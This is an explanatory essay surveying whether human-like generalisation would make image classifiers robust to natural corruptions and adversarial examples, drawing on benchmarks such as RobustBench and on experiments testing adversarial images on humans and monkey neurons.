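# Can machine vision be made robust by solving generalisation?

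## What robustness and generalisation mean for a vision system

Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images. Its most studied task is image classification, in which a program assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". The best classifiers are deep neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) whose values come from examples rather than hand-written rules. They match or beat people on some standard tests, but they also make mistakes that a person would not. Fog, an odd camera angle or an unusual background can turn a right answer into a wrong one. So can a pattern of noise that is computed to cause an error and is too faint for a person to see.

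Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer through changes like these. Generalisation is the ability to give right answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Fog and odd angles are natural changes, which nobody designed to cause errors. The computed noise is an adversarial change, which somebody chose because it makes the network err without changing the correct answer.

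### Training, testing and what a test score covers

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a small benchmark used in much robustness research, consists of colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, so one picture is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through a series of layers, each doing fairly simple arithmetic on the output of the one before, and ends with one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe the classifier as dividing the space of all possible images into labelled regions, with a decision boundary wherever two regions with different labels meet.

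To train a network, an engineer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights step by step until the average loss over the training images is small. The engineer's real aim is a small expected loss, the average over every image the same source could supply. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers estimate it by shuffling a labelled collection, training on one part and counting the correct answers on the rest. The generalisation gap is the difference between the expected loss and the training loss, and the gap would be large for a network that had merely memorised its examples.

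Because the shuffle assigns pictures to the training and test sets at random, both sets share the same cameras, typical backgrounds and photographers' habits. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A score of 95% is therefore a good estimate of how the network will do on more pictures from that source, but weak evidence of how it will do on pictures from anywhere else.

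### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape.

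At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training images favours shape, but people do because of expectations they bring to the task. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on i.i.d. test data but fails on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training set.

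The same thing happens with real photographs. Networks that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

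*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) corrects the most famous example in vision by showing that a widely used network, ResNet-50, leaned on local shape rather than texture. In the earlier test, standard networks shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant answered "elephant", and many researchers concluded that networks go by texture where people go by shape. But the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, and the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% on the shuffled images.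 With a modern training recipe the same architecture kept 62%, so much of the older network's dependence on local shape came from how people had trained it.

According to *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), large models can reduce the problem of shortcuts in fields where texture carries the information, such as tissue slides and textiles. But they need far more computation and may be significantly less accurate than small models trained from scratch with the shortcuts pruned out.

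### Three levels of generalisation

"The model generalises" can therefore mean different things. The weakest meaning is that the model does well on new images of the same kind as its training images, which the ordinary test score measures.

A more demanding claim is that a vision system copes with specific kinds of change. The usual test has been ImageNet-C, which takes photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and applies 15 corruptions such as blur, noise and compression, each at five strengths. The correct labels stay the same. A network that correctly labels blurred photographs without having been trained on any has generalised to blur.

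Whether a test measures generalisation depends on the training data as much as on the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that today's large networks learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are already blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C, which tests networks on such corruptions, may therefore reflect familiarity. Li and colleagues built a replacement from six deliberately strange distortions. One replaces each small tile of the picture with a different picture of similar colour, and another redraws the whole image as bent vertical lines. On a standard statistical measure of the distance between image collections, their set is about 70 units from web data, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

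The strongest claim is general generalisation, which in this report means that a system performs well under any change that leaves the correct answer the same, including changes nobody anticipated. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes "constrained, well-specified" shifts, which are already difficult, from broad, unforeseen ones. Training on rotated images makes a network fairly robust to rotation, but doesn't guarantee that it will be robust to snow. A finite test can refute a claim of general generalisation but can't establish it, because once someone describes a distortion and publishes it, it is a named kind of change rather than an unforeseen one.

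### What counts as an adversarial example

The word "adversarial" also varies in breadth, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives three definitions, each wider than the last. In these definitions, f(x) is the network's answer to an image x, and g(x) is the true answer. Borji calls g an "oracle", meaning expert judgement or accurate measurement, not the opinion of an average person.

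The standard definition puts a limit on the alteration. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for x if

D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ g(x),

where D is some measure of distance between images and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration an attacker may make. Borji's second definition drops the distance and keeps only the requirement that the true answer survive:

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

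(The network must have been right about x to begin with, or there would be nothing to attack.) Rotation, blur and a change of scale now count, however visible they are. The third definition drops the original image as well:

f(x′) ≠ g(x′).

This definition of adversarial examples includes "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. It also includes any ordinary photograph that a network misclassifies, so a network with no adversarial examples would never be wrong.

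Borji treats the second definition as containing the first. That is right only if the perturbation budget, ε, is too small to change what the picture shows, and Borji notes that erasing a few important edges can change this while keeping the image a small distance from the original. In practice, researchers choose ε so that the true label should not change.

The second definition also does not require an attacker, so fog that makes a network err satisfies it as well as computed noise does. Under this definition, adversarial robustness is part of generalisation, and the claim that solving generalisation would solve adversarial examples is close to a tautology. The open questions are then whether anyone can build a system that generalises this well, and what a system that only partly succeeds would withstand.

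A network can have an excellent test score and almost no resistance to attack, because a deliberate attack finds errors that random sampling almost always misses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observe that random noise must be very strong to change a typical network's answer, since the decision boundary is far from the image in most directions, but it is extremely close in a few. The essay *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* describes such failures as so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, yet so numerous that a deliberate search finds them easily.

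### A budget in pixels and a change to the eye

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker may raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to that amount. The total change is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. It is largest when every value changes by the full amount, which gives √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

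Few people would notice a five-degree rotation of the picture in a thumbnail shown on its own. But the rotation moves a point at the edge of the frame, 16 pixels from the centre, by about 1.4 pixels. Where a dark hull meets a bright sky near the edge, some pixels switch from hull to sky. If brightness jumps by 0.6 in all three colours at each such pixel, three of them make nine changed values and a distance of √(9 × 0.6²) = 1.8, which already exceeds the most the whole budget allows. Each of the nine values has changed by about nineteen times as much as an attacker may change it.

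This is true in general, not just in this example. An appendix to *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares every CIFAR-10 test image with a copy altered by a combination of scaling, rotation and shifting. None of the copies falls within the usual budgets, although they look very similar to the originals to a person.

So a network can be perfectly robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255 and still have no guarantee against a tilted camera, which does cause errors. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) searched a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels for the most damaging combination for each image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 3%. Those networks are now old, and 30 degrees is a large rotation, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern networks still struggle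 with realistic shifts as small as a single pixel.

The pixel budget is still worth keeping, mostly because it is exact. Everybody can agree on whether an image lies within it, and two defences tested under it are comparable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, which seems the right way to read all figures based on it.

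### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a given budget. Every robust accuracy figure depends on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and may change. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the network completely.

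Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks tried. Finding the true figure would require checking every permitted alteration to each image, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that this is computationally intractable in general. Researchers instead attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the network on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. For years, researchers overestimated weak defences because they tested them with weak attacks.

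Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to put a floor under the quality of testing. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the previous ones:

- Two of them follow the gradient. They work out which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the network's loss, take a step that way, trim the result back into the budget and repeat, shortening the steps when progress stalls. They differ in the loss they use, because with the standard one a very confident network can produce gradients that round to zero, and the attack then stops for lack of direction.
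- FAB looks for the smallest alteration that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients and only submits altered images and observes the output, up to 5,000 times.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

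RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on it. For CIFAR-10, it limits an attacker's changes to either 8/255 per value or a total Euclidean change of 0.5. For the larger ImageNet pictures, the limit is 4/255 per value. It excludes some defences, such as networks that behave randomly, because these can defeat standard attacks without being any more robust. It accepts attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular defence, and uses the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. Natural corruptions have a separate ranking, which averages accuracy over types and strengths of corruption. Its scores are not comparable with those for attacks, because no attacker picks the worst case.

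In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The most robust model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary classifier, with no defence, reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. After more than a decade of research, the most robust model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, in a task with only ten classes and thumbnail pictures. Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved.

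### Three positions

Borji argues that a system that saw and understood as humans do would withstand both natural and adversarial changes, so the field should aim for generalisation itself. Others agree that such general vision would be good to have but say it is years away. A third view is that engineers should meanwhile improve robustness step by step, by training networks on harder images or even by redesigning objects so that networks can recognise them more easily. Salman and colleagues did this with a landing pad, so that a simulated drone could find it in bad weather.

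## The argument that human-like vision would be robust

The case for aiming at generalisation itself comes down to three premises, though Borji does not number them:

1. Human vision withstands both natural and adversarial changes.
2. A machine that saw as humans do would withstand them too.
3. People can build such a machine.

If all three are true, making machine vision human-like would make it robust to fog, odd angles and computed noise all at once.

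The argument would fail in a different way depending on which premise is false. If small, well-chosen changes can fool people too, a perfect copy of human vision would have the same weakness, although it might still be far more robust than today's networks. If people are robust but resembling them does not make a machine robust, engineers could build a machine that resembled people in every way they had thought to measure, and an attacker could still break it. If nobody can build a machine with human-like vision, or not for decades, the other premises may be true without helping anyone who is fitting cameras to cars this year.

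Borji calls human vision "the existing proof" that a system can be both accurate and robust. He was responding to researchers who had argued that improving one must reduce the other, and a single working example is enough to refute that. But the example doesn't show that a machine resembling human vision in some respects will also be both accurate and robust.

### What "seeing as humans do" would have to mean

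As before, f(x) is the network's answer to an image x, and g(x) is the true answer. Let h(x) be the answer a person would give. On the strongest reading of premise 2, a machine sees as humans do if f(x) = h(x) for every possible image. Suppose people are robust, so that h(x′) = g(x′) whenever someone alters an image x to produce x′ without changing the true answer. Then f(x′) = h(x′) = g(x′), so the machine is robust too.

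This argument holds by definition, so it doesn't help an engineer build a robust system. If human-like vision means agreeing with people on every image, including every image an attacker might make, then it is robust, but the definition includes no method for achieving that agreement.

On the weakest reading, the machine only has to agree with people on ordinary photographs. Premise 2 is then a substantial claim, but nothing supports it. Ordinary classifiers contradict it, because they classify clean images very accurately but have almost no resistance to attack.

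The version worth debating is an intermediate one, in which a machine becomes robust by sharing some property of human vision that engineers can build or measure, without having to agree with humans completely. Advocates of human-like vision disagree about what that property is.

### Agreement on average and in the worst case

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, explain why the weak reading fails. People classify images using a function they can't write down, so engineers try to teach it to a network with a fixed set of labelled images. The network's function agrees with the human one on the training images, on new test images, under random noise and, lately, on many out-of-distribution images. But the two functions are not exactly the same, and an attacker looks for the places where they differ. A fixed test set can only measure whether they agree in most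 cases, so someone has to search for exceptions to test whether they agree in all of them.

A lecture from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, puts the same contrast into two formulas. Ordinary training aims for a low expected loss,

E[loss(θ, x, y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Robustness requires a low value of

E[max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

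where Δ is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make. The second formula still averages over photographs, but it takes the most damaging alteration of each one.

A network can pass random testing and still make a huge number of errors that an attacker could exploit. The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets an attacker move each of a picture's 3,072 values up to 8 steps in either direction, which gives 17 settings per value. A single picture therefore has about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. If a network misread only one in a billion billion of them, random testing would almost certainly find no errors, but there would be more than 10³⁷⁶⁰, and the attacker needs to find only one.

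The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a much simpler case, an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They placed points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions, and trained a network to classify which sphere each point was on. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million samples, which shows only, with 95% confidence, that its error rate was below about 3 in 10 million. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and along most of its axes the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres. It had learned a boundary that worked almost everywhere, but not the rule that every point is either 1 or 1.3 from the centre.

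### Three things "mimic" can mean

Mimicking human vision could mean copying the brain's mechanisms, giving the same answers people give, or understanding objects and scenes as people do. A machine could do any one of these without doing the others.

Borji calls robustness and generalisation "two sides of the same coin" and wants researchers to study them together. Borji argues that existing networks all use much the same building blocks and that the solution may not be among those blocks, so researchers may do better to invent entirely new classes of model than to repair the old ones. Borji's leading candidate for what is missing is feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones and are more common in the brain than forward connections.

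This is a reasonable guess, but the brain differs from an artificial network in many ways. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, point out that neuroscientists have found more than a hundred types of neuron, and that real circuits are probably far more complicated than artificial ones. Nobody knows which differences matter for robustness.

There is some evidence that more brain-like networks are also more robust. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared networks with people and with neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. When Kar disrupted the appearance of moving objects but preserved their motion, people and macaque neurons remained robust, while most video recognition models did poorly. Models that learn by predicting did well, and they also matched the neurons most closely. This supports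 premise 2 for one kind of change, but it does not show how the same models would do against an attacker who knew their weights.

Copying a primate's visual machinery would not automatically give a machine human concepts. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that monkeys can generalise many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on culturally defined categories. In this respect they behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. Yet macaque neurons passed Kar's test, so some of the robustness that engineers want may not depend on human understanding.

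Engineers can also try to make a machine's answers about images match people's, without copying how people arrive at them. For *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, three of them visual: estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting attention. Human and AI judges then tried to tell the two apart in 72,191 tests. Passing such a test shows that a machine's answers look human on a sample of inputs. This is again average agreement, which is little evidence of how the machine would respond to inputs designed to expose a difference.

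Fort also wants machines to give the same answers as people, both on ordinary images and on adversarial ones, which are altered to fool a network. Fort treats adversarial images as a small version of the alignment problem, which is how to get powerful AI systems to act on human values and intentions. In both cases, engineers use examples to teach something that people can't spell out, and rare failures remain that anyone who searches can find. Fort considers vision the easier case because it is more constrained and has established benchmarks. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images, seems to Fort to fix errors one by one when there are too many possible errors to cover. Fort looks to biology instead, for example with a classifier that views each picture at several resolutions at once. The analogy with alignment is a good reason to work on adversarial images,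 but it isn't evidence that imitating biology will make vision robust to them.

Wieland Brendel's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen wants vision models that "reason about the world like humans". It attributes the gap between people and machines to statistical shortcuts. The group argues that because shortcuts are enough to do well in training, machines never learn that scenes consist of objects, that objects consist of parts, or which causes produce which effects. It notes that a person learns to drive safely in a few thousand kilometres, while a machine needs billions. The group studies where people and machines differ and tries to close the gaps with new training signals and architectures.

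This sense of "mimic" offers the most plausible reason why achieving one property might also achieve all the others. A system that recognised a cow by its body, head and legs would not rely on the grass in the background, so it would still recognise a cow on a beach.

Yuille and Liu make the idea more concrete, starting with a count of possible images. A graphics program can draw a single object using only 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and surface texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, it can produce 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. A person sees about 10⁹ images a year, at 30 per second. So people can't have learned to see by encountering every possible image, and no dataset will let a network learn that way either.

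Yuille and Liu think that part of the answer will be compositional models, which represent an object as parts joined according to rules, and each part as smaller parts. A learner that could master the 13 settings separately and then combine them would have 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 cases to learn, rather than 10³⁹. One of their examples is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted and overlapping letters that websites have used to keep out programs. A compositional model detects parts, identifies possible letters, and then checks each one against the whole picture, so it can explain a missing stroke by another letter covering it. Such models did well on these puzzles, much better than ordinary deep networks.

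The difficulty is learning the parts and the rules, and researchers don't agree on what kind of rules to look for. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017), from Yuille's group, calls the general approach arguably the most promising route to the abilities of human vision, but reports that it had not yet produced algorithms that could compete with deep networks. The count of 10³⁹ images shows only that a network can't memorise every case. A network that learned to separate the 13 factors by itself wouldn't need to, and Yuille and Liu leave open whether deep networks can do this.

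Attacks are a harder problem for this approach. Yuille and Liu expect compositional models to be harder to fool, because engineers can inspect and diagnose them. But they say that attackers can target any vision algorithm, and that most of the alternatives would be easier to attack than deep networks. A detector for legs or wheels is itself a classifier of pixels, so an attacker can target it with noise. Understanding objects would help with misleading backgrounds such as grass and beaches, but it protects against computed noise only if the machine also perceives the parts robustly.

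### Whether a robust machine has to be human-like

Under Borji's definition the target is the true label, so whether a model agrees with people is irrelevant. Human likeness is then only a means of getting the label right, and it is not sufficient where people are wrong, because a machine whose answer f(x) matched the human answer h(x) on every image would make every human mistake.

*Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an optical illusion and that AI vision networks do not. The article presents this difference as a failing of the networks, but a robot that needs to know where an object really is might be better off without the shift.

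Other illusions are by-products of useful abilities. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) discusses a drawing of a partly shadowed checkerboard in which a "black" square and a "white" square are exactly the same grey. People can't see them as the same because their visual system corrects for the shadow. This correction misleads them about the pixels but lets them see correctly that the squares on the board are different colours. The same kind of correction makes a stop sign look red in any light. Brooks thinks that networks lack it, which would help to explain why a few pieces of black and white tape made one misclassify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Even an engineer who wanted only correct answers would therefore have good reason to copy this part of human vision.

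Borji uses the comparison in much the same way. People rely on features such as outlines, edges and corners, which survive most changes to an image, so human vision is a guide to what a machine should look for. But according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a newspaper report on a New York University study, more than 200 networks consistently did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. Borji adds that a model which reliably predicted the true labels would behave much as people do, since human experts supply the labels. On that account, human-like answers result from robustness rather than cause it.

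No one has shown that human-like vision is necessary for robustness, either. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers on whether ordinary methods could be enough. Paul Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify all altered images correctly than to classify most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful search could find, and did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. The essay leans cautiously towards Christiano's view. If he is right, scaling up present methods could make machine vision robust without a new theory of how people see.

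### How far off such a machine is

The view that general generalisation in vision is years away is reconstructed from what the sceptics say about robustness and about AI more widely. None of them states it explicitly. Even Borji warns of "a long and tedious path".

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, an essay from 2023, comes closest to addressing this argument. It considers the hope that a system with human-level ability would have learned representations as good as a person's and would be no easier to fool. It offers KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do, as a counterexample. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of their games. The essay calls it unlikely that anyone will solve adversarial robustness in the next decade, given the limited progress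 in the previous one.

KataGo is good evidence that skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence against premise 2, because it is superhuman at Go without playing or learning as a person does. The essay allows that systems that are both general and human-level might be naturally robust.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts most of the argument and doubts only that anyone yet knows how to achieve human-like generalisation. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that human robustness is "staggering". He regards people as proof that such generalisation is possible. But he expected existing methods to improve for a while and then peter out, and said that much depends on understanding reliable generalisation. A commenter on the forum post *Sutskever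 refuses to answer the Q* objects that researchers such as Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton forecast human-level AI in 5 to 20 years without explaining why it couldn't take 5 to 20 months or 50 to 200 years. The objection applies equally to confident claims that general vision is far away.

How long it takes probably depends on what makes people robust. Sutskever suspects an undiscovered principle of learning, because people also learn reliably in mathematics and programming, which evolution can hardly have prepared them for. But he grants that evolution may have contributed a great deal to vision. Brooks, who wrote in 2018 that computer vision was "nowhere near" solved, describes the correction for shadows as one of perhaps a hundred tricks that human perception has evolved. Somebody might find a single principle next year, but engineers would have to reproduce a hundred tricks one at a time,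 much like the step-by-step improvement that Borji hoped to get beyond.

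## How robust human vision is

The first premise is that human vision withstands both natural and adversarial changes. The evidence is much better for natural changes, because psychologists can test them directly, for example by blurring a photograph, showing it to people and counting the right answers. Researchers can't attack a person the way they attack a network, so the evidence on adversarial changes is indirect. That evidence has also become less favourable to the premise as attacks have improved.

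### Noise, blur and lost contrast

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports 82,880 answers from twelve laboratory experiments, each on a different way of degrading a picture. Three to six people took part in each experiment. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback signals in the brain, because the networks being compared with people had no such signals. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

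*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports the exact human scores for noise and contrast. For the noise experiment, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale, reduced its contrast to 30% and shifted each pixel's brightness by a random amount between −w and w, on a scale from 0 to 1. People were right 80.5% of the time without noise, 75.1% at w = 0.1, 45.6% at w = 0.35 and 16.8% at w = 0.6. VGG-16, a standard network of the time, was right 89.9% of the time without noise but only 44.0% at w = 0.1.

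Lowering the contrast moves every brightness towards mid-grey. People scored above 90% at full contrast but did no better than guessing at 1% contrast, where VGG-16 still scored 17.5%. The 2018 experiment also blurred pictures 224 pixels wide, using filters with a standard deviation of up to 40 pixels, and people clearly outperformed all three networks. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), reports that no network came close to human robustness to blur, even after other gaps had narrowed.

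The study tested only a few observers, mostly students in their twenties, and one was an author. The scores probably understate what people can do, because each picture was shown only briefly, weak and strong noise came in random order, and a missed click counted as an error.

Practice might explain some of people's success with fog and rain, which they have seen often, but not their success with "eidolons", computer-scrambled pictures meant to resemble what people see out of the corner of the eye. At a medium strength of scrambling, people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%. Hardly anyone has practised on eidolons, so this is some of the best evidence that people have something like general generalisation. Borji mentions extreme rotation, scaling and blur as limits to this ability, and adds that people are bad at recognising objects in photographic negatives.

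### Altered images shown to people

Studies of adversarial change measure alterations in different ways, so Euclidean distance is used here as a common scale. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values. If each runs from 0 to 1, the distance from all black to all white is √150,528, or about 388. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. The usual limit for ImageNet attacks, 4/255 per value, allows a distance of at most about 6.

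It is also unclear what fooling a person would mean. The correct answer for a photograph normally comes from people, and if it were whatever they see at the time, nobody could fool them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, took the original photograph's label as correct, kept the alterations small enough that a person with unlimited time would still agree with that label, and gave participants almost no time.

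The researchers computed each alteration on ten networks at once, because a pattern that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system that the attacker can't inspect. They added a filter to the front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black and white, and pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The alteration changed pixel values by up to 32/255, a distance of up to 49, and a change of that size is easy to notice on a screen.

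Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on the originals. As a control, the experimenters also added each pattern upside down, which keeps it equally strong but makes it almost never fool a network. Of the 35, 22 did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, and estimate that the altered images raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

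Borji objects that the alterations were visible, that the effect was small and that an ordinary distortion such as blur might explain it. Another test in the experiment partly addresses the last objection. Elsayed and colleagues showed people images such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to networks, and asked whether each image was of a cat or a dog. People chose the animal that the alteration targeted more often than chance. Blur can make an aeroplane harder to recognise, but it is hard to see why it would make one look more like a dog than a cat.

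Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with more time resist these images. Feedback in the brain may correct the first impression, which would support Borji's guess about what networks lack. Or people with more time may still be vulnerable, but to different images from those that fool networks. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the alteration and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that the pattern may simply have covered details that people needed.

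Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess how a machine has misread a picture. In their first experiment, 200 people saw meaningless patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Each pattern appeared with two labels, the network's and a random one. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When another group had all 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance.

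*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that the 88% figure makes weak agreement look strong, because a participant could beat chance by matching the network on only two of the 48 pictures. The average participant matched it on about 10% of them, when guessing would give 2%. The researchers then tested ten of the pictures using alternatives to the network's label that also fitted what people could see. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement on these ten pictures was only 28.5%, when guessing would give 25%.

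These experiments provide little evidence about the first premise. The patterns weren't pictures of anything, so they had no correct answer for an attacker to preserve, and a person can guess that a machine will answer "volcano" without seeing a volcano. Zhou and Firestone also used altered handwritten digits, which do have a correct answer. But for the digits, they had to ask people which one they would pick if they couldn't give their first impression, and people agreed with the network 16% of the time on average, compared with 11% for guessing.

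Veerabadran and colleagues provide much better evidence. They used alterations of between 2/255 and 16/255 per value, which covers the budgets common in robustness research, and let people look for as long as they liked. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments. In one of them, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, but something else, such as an omelette.

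With alterations of size 2/255, people chose the copy that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with the size of the alteration, but even at 16/255 people made few mistakes when classifying a single altered image. So these alterations do influence people in the same direction as networks, but the effect is tiny and appears only when people have no better reason to choose one image over the other.

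### Single neurons and stronger attacks

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) altered images to change the responses of brain cells rather than a subject's answers. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the recognition area that Kar also studied. They used a network that predicted each site's response to compute the alterations that should change that response the most. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds. Over six days, the researchers used each day's recordings to improve the network before the next session.

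The alterations had distances between 1 and 10. At a distance of 1, people comparing the altered and original images could tell them apart only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The recording sites were roughly ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. A distance between 2.5 and 4 was typically enough to make a site respond as strongly to the kind of picture that normally activated it least as it normally did to the kind that activated it most.

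Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox because the animal's vision seems robust even though its individual neurons do not. They suggest that either primate recognition is less robust than people think, or some later stage corrects the errors. In a reply, *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog deny there is a paradox. If the brain represents "dog" by a pattern across many neurons, an attacker can change one neuron's response without changing the animal's answer. Robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. This seems right, and the experiment did not test what the monkey thought it saw. Researchers have since turned to larger groups of neurons, as in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025).

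The most serious challenge to the premise comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who used adversarially trained networks to compute alterations to pictures. These networks have learned to ignore many of the faint patterns that fool ordinary ones, so an attack on them probably has to change features that matter to people as well. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

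With alterations of distance 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the alterations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, was also ineffective. Extra time made little difference, at least between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste is not a good explanation for the errors.

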